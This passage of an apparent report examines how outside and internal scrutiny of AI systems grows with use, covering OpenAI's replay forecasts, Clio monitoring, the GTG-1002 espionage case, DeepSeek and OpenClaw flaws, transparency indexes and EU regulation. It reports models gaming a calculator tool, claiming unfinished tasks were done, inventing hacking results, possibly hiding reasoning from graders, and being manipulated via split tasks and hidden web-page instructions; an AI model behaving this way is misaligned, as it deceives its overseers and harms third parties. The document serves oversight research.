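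The last two rows concern the kinds of harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Both rates were forecast to fall slightly, but they rose. The rise in reinforced delusions may be due to chance, since the GPT-5.2 figure rests on about seven cases, but replies that encouraged dependence became more than twice as common. Even so, OpenAI could measure both behaviours without waiting for anyone to complain. At 1 billion replies a day, a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 would mean 52,000 replies daily. However, the graders judged only one reply at a time, which works better for detecting an openly harmful answer than an influence that builds up over months.

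A forecast can closely match the outcome even if both rates are wrong, because the same graders produced both. If the graders miss half of all cases, both figures are half what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate. In the earlier notation, the method predicts p × d rather than p.

Real conversations also make more convincing tests than invented ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations, which included sets of coding and mathematics problems. It seems to have relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a developer with little traffic would struggle to imitate ordinary conversations.

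### What the replay leaves out

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be detected reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect one only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, which is why the detection threshold given earlier is about 0.003%.

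These limits come from sample size, and OpenAI has far more traffic than it replayed. A product with 200,000 suitable conversations a month could run much the same study, so most of ChatGPT's extra volume adds nothing to this kind of study until OpenAI pays to replay and grade more of it. But a developer would need 100 million conversations to expect ten examples of a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and only a very widely used product has that many.

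The sample is also limited to users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business subscriptions, other companies' software and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It therefore leaves out some of the most private conversations and much of the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser.

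Agents pose a further problem, because an unreleased model that can act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool responses. The simulation had become hard to recognise, but this alone does not show that forecasts based on it would be accurate.

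Several of the graders depend on the model's written reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. If future models' reasoning is harder to read, or if they learn to hide their intentions, those graders will miss deliberate falsehoods both in the simulation and after release.

OpenAI is also reporting on itself, and it chose the behaviours, the sample and the graders. It is candid in places, reporting the failed prediction and correcting two errors even though both corrections weakened the case for the method. But outsiders can't repeat the study on the original conversations.

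### Public conversations as a substitute

Independent researchers lack this evidence because users' conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether the public WildChat conversations could be used instead. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

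The results with WildChat were worse than with OpenAI's recent traffic, but still useful. In the main paper's comparison of three releases, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's traffic. WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they date from 2023 and 2024, before that model existed. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled.

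WildChat did much worse on the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these behaviours than for the rest. That seems inconsistent with the average of 3.6, which covers eight behaviours including these six, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. WildChat's worse results on these behaviours are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outsider can learn little from such data about long agent sessions or conversations that last for months.

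Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the ranking from this test almost matched the ranking from Petri. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

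### Searching live use for abuse

Developers also monitor conversations for signs of abuse, as they happen or soon afterwards. Automated classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, can flag individual conversations that appear to break the rules. But some abuse shows up only when someone compares many conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic makes such comparisons. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description, so that analysts can study patterns without reading the conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the conversations together revealed a coordinated network of automated accounts, which the company removed.

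Larger volumes help this kind of search because rare patterns form groups big enough to notice. To protect privacy, Clio's ordinary analyses discard groups with few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would reach that minimum in a sample of about 5 million. Anthropic drops the minimum when it searches for abuse, and authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

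Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, which would come to about $490,000 for a billion. A developer that keeps paying can therefore have a review exponent close to 1 for automated reading. But people investigate the suspicious groups of conversations, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone, so human review could still lag behind volume.

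Clio also revealed gaps in the classifiers, which had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures don't measure how much abuse the classifiers catch in general, because they come from groups that stood out as weak points and the classifiers were compared with another model's judgement. The classifiers also flagged harmless conversations, including requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

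### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

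The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude's compliance was a fault as this report defines the term, and every step of it passed through Anthropic's systems. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

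Anthropic does not say when the campaign began. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported in its discussion of a congressional hearing on the campaign that Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. This puts the start around the beginning of September. Two weeks is quick for an espionage investigation, but it was long enough for the attackers to get into several organisations. Banning an account does not recover stolen data, so the earlier distinction between recurring faults and irreversible actions applies here.

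Outside experts have questioned how new the campaign was. Michael Coates, a former security executive, told a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that its techniques "may not be novel", though he considered the degree of automation a meaningful change (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which the company regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

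Verification is a more serious problem. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces that would help other investigators look for the same attackers. The training company AI CERTs says some researchers, whom it doesn't name, urge caution because independent validation is limited. Anthropic notified the authorities and affected organisations, so others may be able to confirm parts of the account, but the public still depends on Anthropic for the 80% to 90% estimate and the attribution to China.

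### What share of abuse developers find

Later publications cover many more cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They see signs of a real shift towards more dangerous activity but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

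Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams and surveillance to biological misuse. In one case, a Russian espionage group had targeted more than 20 organisations. In another, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further victims. An API key is the credential that gives a program access to a model.

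None of this shows what share of abuse Anthropic finds, because the number of abusive accounts that went unnoticed is unknown. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them, and the September report presents its cases as notable rather than typical. Anthropic also sees only the use of Claude, so it misses any part of an operation that uses another company's model or one the attackers run themselves.

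A developer could estimate the total number of abusive accounts by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose its classifiers find 600 abusive accounts, investigators working separately find 200, and 150 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers have found 75% of the investigators' cases. If they find the same share of all abusive accounts, the total is about 800, of which the two methods together have found 650. The estimate would be too low if both methods tended to catch the same conspicuous users. Staff could also imitate abuse on test accounts and count how often the monitoring detects it.

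Conspicuous users are probably easier to catch. GTG-1002's sustained activity exposed it, and a slower campaign might have lasted longer. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often look ordinary in the number and type of techniques they use. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score but used a similar range of techniques to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Developers may therefore find a larger share of abusive activity than of abusive users, and the users they miss are not necessarily the least dangerous.

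The uncertainty also affects reports of no abuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which it notes have additional safeguards. If its monitoring catches one case in ten (d = 0.1), finding none is compatible with about 30 cases under the earlier formula, 3/d.

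## Researchers, security testers and journalists

People outside an AI company cannot search its users' conversations, but they can choose which systems to examine, and they have good reasons to choose popular ones. A security firm wins customers by finding a flaw in a widely discussed product. Journalists want stories that concern their readers, and academics want results that apply to many people. If these incentives are strong, outside scrutiny of a product should rise soon after its popularity does. Two AI products became popular suddenly enough to test this prediction.

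### DeepSeek and OpenClaw

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had been releasing language models since late 2023, but only specialists knew it well. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that within about a week, DeepSeek's app was number one in Apple's App Store and investors were selling American technology shares.

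This surge in adoption led the cloud-security firm Wiz to examine DeepSeek's systems, according to a Wiz researcher cited in TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Within minutes, Wiz found a database on the open internet that required no password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, nine days after the release of R1.

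Wiz found the database through a routine search, listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public subdomains and checking them for unusual open ports. CPO Magazine pointed out that because standard scanning was enough, others may well have found the database before Wiz. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, so if the database was open from then on, the exposure lasted about three weeks. Almost any competent tester could have ended it sooner, but only after deciding that DeepSeek was worth checking.

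The open database was a fault in the company's computer systems, but tests of the model's behaviour followed just as quickly. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests drawn at random from a standard collection.

Something similar happened with OpenClaw a year later. It is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, where it can read files, run commands and use their email and messaging accounts. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It became popular in January 2026, when over 145,000 people marked it as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks.

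Most of the early reports of its security problems date from the same month. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. The researcher could use them to read the passwords and keys for connected services and gain full control of the software container in which the agent ran. On 26 January, other researchers demonstrated an attack that used a poisoned "skill", an add-on that gives the agent new abilities. Another researcher's scan in late January found nearly a thousand publicly accessible installations, according to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) records that the security company DepthFirst discovered a flaw in OpenClaw itself at about the same time.

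Few people had installed OpenClaw in November, so nobody could have found a thousand exposed installations then. Growing use created that problem and also attracted the people who reported it. The flaw DepthFirst reported is better evidence that popularity brings scrutiny, because OpenClaw's code had been public since its release. If the flaw was there from the start, it went unreported for about two months while OpenClaw was obscure, but was reported within a few weeks of the program becoming famous.

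DeepSeek and OpenClaw both support the claim that experts follow popularity, but in both cases the experts were responding to a sudden rise. A product that gains the same number of users over three years may never give a security firm an obvious moment to publish its findings. Both products were also newsworthy for other reasons. DeepSeek was a cheap rival to American models, and OpenClaw was an agent with unusually broad access to its users' lives. A stronger test would compare them with similar products that stayed obscure, though the flaws in obscure products are hard to count.

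Popularity also attracts attackers. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* warned of active threats to OpenClaw's users, including malicious extensions, and Adversa AI reported that cryptocurrency scammers exploited the project within a week of it going viral. More scrutiny therefore helps users only if the people who report flaws find them before attackers do, or soon afterwards.

### Which models researchers study

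Medicine has good counts of which models academics test. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up 65.7% of the models evaluated. Google's Gemini and its predecessor Bard were second with 13.1%.

Narrower reviews show the same order. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 170 of 187 studies tested ChatGPT, 15 tested Meta's LLaMA models and 6 tested the Chinese model ChatGLM. The table gives the number of studies per model for three other reviews: *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* and *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education*.

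| Field | Studies | ChatGPT or other OpenAI models | Gemini | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation | 42 | 40 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Patient education materials | 30 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Diabetes education | 21 | 21 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek provides another before-and-after comparison. An earlier review, *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, counted 218 uses of models across 142 studies and listed none for DeepSeek. In the three later reviews, DeepSeek appears in 17% to 24% of studies, more often than Claude, which had been on the market since 2023. DeepSeek's fame probably explains much of this, although it is also cheap to test.

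Researchers sometimes say they chose a model because it was popular. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that it focused on ChatGPT because it was by far the most widely used, and cites an estimate that ChatGPT received 76% of web traffic to generative AI services in early 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Bard. ChatGPT therefore had about 11 times Bard's traffic, but in Chen and colleagues' counts, OpenAI's models had only 5 times as many evaluations as Google's, so Google's models received about twice as many evaluations per visit.

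This corresponds to a review exponent of roughly 0.7, but the estimate is very rough because it covers only two companies and compares one early snapshot of web traffic with several years of studies, during which Gemini gained many users. Still, it suggests that the heavy concentration on ChatGPT is no greater than expected from its use, and that a large competitor isn't neglected.

Smaller systems, and systems popular mainly outside the English-speaking world, are studied less. Doubao, one of the most widely used chatbots in China, appears in only one of the 21 diabetes studies, though five of them came from China. Scrutiny seems to depend on a system's popularity among researchers, which can differ a good deal from its number of users. Some researchers try to correct for this. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) tested three widely deployed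 American models and added GLM 5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to see whether its results held beyond the most commonly studied providers.

Many studies may still reveal few faults. Of the studies that Chen and colleagues identified, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Another test of ChatGPT on multiple-choice questions would add little to the hundreds before it and would not show how the model affects a patient's decisions.

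Academic publishing is also slow. The patient education review includes a 2025 paper based on tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard from November and December 2023. By the time the paper appeared, Google had renamed Bard and OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. A developer could hardly have used the results to fix a fault in a current product.

### What outsiders can examine

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's public replies. If the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, researchers can also run the model on their own machines, repeat a test thousands of times and alter the model to see what changes. Neither form of access includes the developer's logs, training data or internal versions, so outsiders can often prove that a fault exists but not how many people have encountered it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman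 and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models after release.

Journalists sometimes get past these limits through leaks. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that had permitted the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic conversation. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages. Outside testers might have found such replies, but they could not have shown that Meta's rules allowed them.

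Terms of service can deter people from testing AI systems. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have forbidden users from bypassing its safety measures, which researchers must try to do to find out whether the measures work. A company can also close a tester's account, as the image-generation company Midjourney did to the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model reproduced scenes from films.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for independent research. AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and an independent process would decide who qualifies. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Someone trying to misuse a model can also claim to be a researcher, and their prompts may look the same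 as a real researcher's. Longpre and colleagues therefore relied on third-party review and on the example of computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly.

Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These often cover ordinary security problems but not the model's behaviour. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, it excluded the content of the model's replies. Some later programmes are broader. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that worked across many dangerous subjects. A bounty can attract skilled people who would otherwise look for flaws elsewhere, though the company decides what counts as a flaw.

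Outside testers sometimes get access to models before release, but they may not have long. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. METR, a non-profit which evaluates AI models, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that month, and it warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal further capabilities. ChatGPT's audience had grown about fivefold since late 2023. At least over that period, scrutiny by outside testers seems to have shrunk while use grew.

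### Whether disclosure has grown with use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group based mainly at American universities has compiled since 2023, measures how much companies publish about their main models. Companies get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they publish, such as a model's size or their policy towards good-faith researchers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition, for which Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. These were still the latest results in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

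Part of the fall in the average score is due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition added indicators and made several existing ones more demanding. That edition also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. The averages therefore can't show how far transparency declined.

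Comparisons between companies are more useful, because all of them faced the new indicators. Of the nine companies scored in both years, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, raised their scores, with IBM reaching 95. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. OpenAI became less transparent relative to its main rivals while ChatGPT's audience more than doubled. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% in 2025.

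Wide use does not seem to make a company open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and have far fewer users than OpenAI, Google or Meta. DeepSeek scored 32 in the year it became famous, even though it publishes its models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but gain little from a very good one.

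There is less information about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 agents, based on public documents and corrections from developers, not on tests of the agents. Eight of the facts concern safety, such as whether an outside party had tested the agent. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found documents showing third-party testing for only three agents, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a system card, a document on a system's abilities and risks, that covered the agent rather than just the underlying model.

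Here the famous companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Among agents, then, more prominent developers do seem to disclose more, although large companies also have more staff to write such documents. The researchers may have missed some documents, and 77% of the developers did not respond when asked for corrections.

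The selection favoured prominent products. An agent qualified if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry initiatives. Staufer and colleagues mention another list of over 600 systems described as agents, so at least 95% of those are missing from the index. Nearly all the indexed agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A little-known agent built on one of these models benefits from tests of that model, but those tests do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's developer has added.

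Outsiders can find faults even when a company discloses very little. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. Yet security researchers identified several weaknesses in it in 2025, including one that let instructions hidden in a web page take control of the agent. The index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, which are among the best documented. The other 22 are not necessarily safer, since fewer people may have examined them.

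### Many users and few inspectors

The idea that wide use exposes faults has a long history in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Raymond meant a large community of testers and fellow developers, but people often apply his law to any popular program, as though every user were also checking the code.

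Heartbleed shows that a serious flaw can remain in widely used software for years before it becomes known. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A computer could send a server a short message, give a much greater length for it, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw entered a public release in March 2012 and became known in April 2014. By then it affected roughly half a million websites that browsers trusted.

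Hundreds of millions of people had used OpenSSL without knowing it, and they had no way to notice the Heartbleed flaw. Attacks did not leave a trace even in a server's ordinary logs. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The flaw went unreported for two years, until a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within weeks of each other. They found it because they had the skill and looked in the right place, and the large number of users had not made it easier to find. Technology companies pledged nearly $4 million to support OpenSSL and similar projects only after the damage was done.

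The xz backdoor of 2024 gives the law more support. Xz is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and a single volunteer had largely maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 this person released a version with hidden code that could let an attacker take control of affected computers remotely. Part of the attack was only in the packaged release, where reviewers were less likely to look than in the public code repository.

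Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later. While measuring a database's performance, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the tampered version had reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions. Wide distribution helped, because it put the program on the computer of someone able to recognise the problem. But many thousands of other users had apparently seen nothing wrong, and Freund might never have investigated if the backdoor had run faster.

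Studies of large software projects have tested the law more systematically. In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This does not prove that extra developers cause vulnerabilities, because files that many people change tend to be larger and more complex. People may also search important files harder and find more of their flaws.

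In 2014, Meneely and colleagues studied about 159,000 code reviews for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities the reviewers had missed, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain them if the reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities.

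Public model weights are harder to inspect than public code. A programmer could find the mistake that caused Heartbleed by reading OpenSSL's source code, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. Researchers mostly have to test the model, and a million downloads by people who use it for their own work add very little to that testing.

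## Regulators, courts and business customers

Researchers and journalists mostly see what a company chooses to show them. A regulator can order the company to hand over documents, and a large customer can refuse to buy until the seller answers its questions. In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. Several laws also tie scrutiny to size by adding duties once a product or company passes a threshold.

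### Size thresholds in law

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the group, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function for the six months to March 2026.

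By January 2027, OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to minors, users' well-being, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also have an outside audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

The law has lagged well behind the growth in use. OpenAI reported about 41 million search users for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, and about 120 million for the next six months. The Commission designated ChatGPT about ten months after OpenAI published the second figure. It had designated its first group of platforms in April 2023, and their first audit reports became public about 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit report would appear in spring 2028, after about two and a half years above the threshold.

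The designation may also miss much of what ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that many conversations involve no web search and that it is unsettled whether the strict duties cover them. OpenAI must assess "related systems", which might include the chat function. It is therefore unclear whether the duties cover the private conversations behind the families' lawsuits. Researchers without vetted status have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and there is very little of it because most conversations are private.

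The EU AI Act, which covers the models themselves, mainly uses a threshold for training computation: it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", even if nobody has used it yet. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end-users, but sets no threshold for it.

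California, New York and Illinois measure an AI developer's size by its revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has a revenue threshold and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

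Revenue lags behind use. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose first model became hugely popular in January could avoid the extra duties until the following year. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few sales could avoid them for longer.

Scrutiny jumps once at each threshold. Roblox, with about 46.6 million EU users, and ChatGPT, with more than three times as many, both need one outside audit a year, and ChatGPT would still need only one if its use doubled. Above the threshold, review barely grows with use (a review exponent close to 0) unless auditors or officials decide to do more. This matters more for rare faults than for common ones, which even a small sample would reveal.

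### Staff and budgets

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, request access to their models and evaluate them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff when these powers began. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, puts the number at 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

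The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion of the AI Office by 38 people, but these were probably the AI safety unit itself rather than additions to it. Adding 38 people would have doubled the unit's size, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that still put it at about 40.

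Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole AI Office at about 145 people and says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. Hiring is slow, largely because EU salaries can't compete with the industry's. Growing the supervising unit from 40 to 150 people would nearly quadruple it, but the number of people in the EU using ChatGPT's search function grew by about the same factor in a single year.

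Under the DSA, funding for supervision can increase as services grow, because the Commission charges designated services a yearly fee that depends partly on their number of users. But the fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.

National authorities are responsible for other AI systems, and some countries are not ready. In November 2026 the Commission was pressing Estonia to set up AI supervision, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Estonia's justice minister said the decisions could come after the next parliament convenes, and that she would prefer a single EU authority.

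The United States has a government centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear the arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence.

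The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is much larger, but it oversees most of the economy. Its chairman told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to reduce its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

Regulators can miss violations of the rules they enforce. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors later examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, perhaps because job applicants seldom know that an employer has used one.

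More staff might not solve the problem. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish cases where scale means more of the same harm from cases where it creates new kinds of harm. They argue that when scale creates new kinds of harm, lawmakers can't assume that more enforcement will be proportionately more effective. Lawsuits over individual false statements, for instance, do little against automated misinformation. They use copyright complaints to show how institutions tend to adapt. Online platforms received too many to handle one by one, so they built automated systems, which work faster but also block some legitimate material.

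### The first inquiries under the new powers

The Commission first used its AI Act powers within a month of receiving them, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported early on. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU.

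One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies because they had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. A regulator can therefore also reach developers that few journalists or researchers would think to examine.

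It is unclear whether the Commission could have punished a refusal to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says that a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine for a misleading answer.

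The safety requests were a response to several incidents in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, not to growth in public use. The Commission learned of the incidents from the companies involved. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so how far it applied to the best-known case is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that officials found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and that legal experts disagree about the law's scope.

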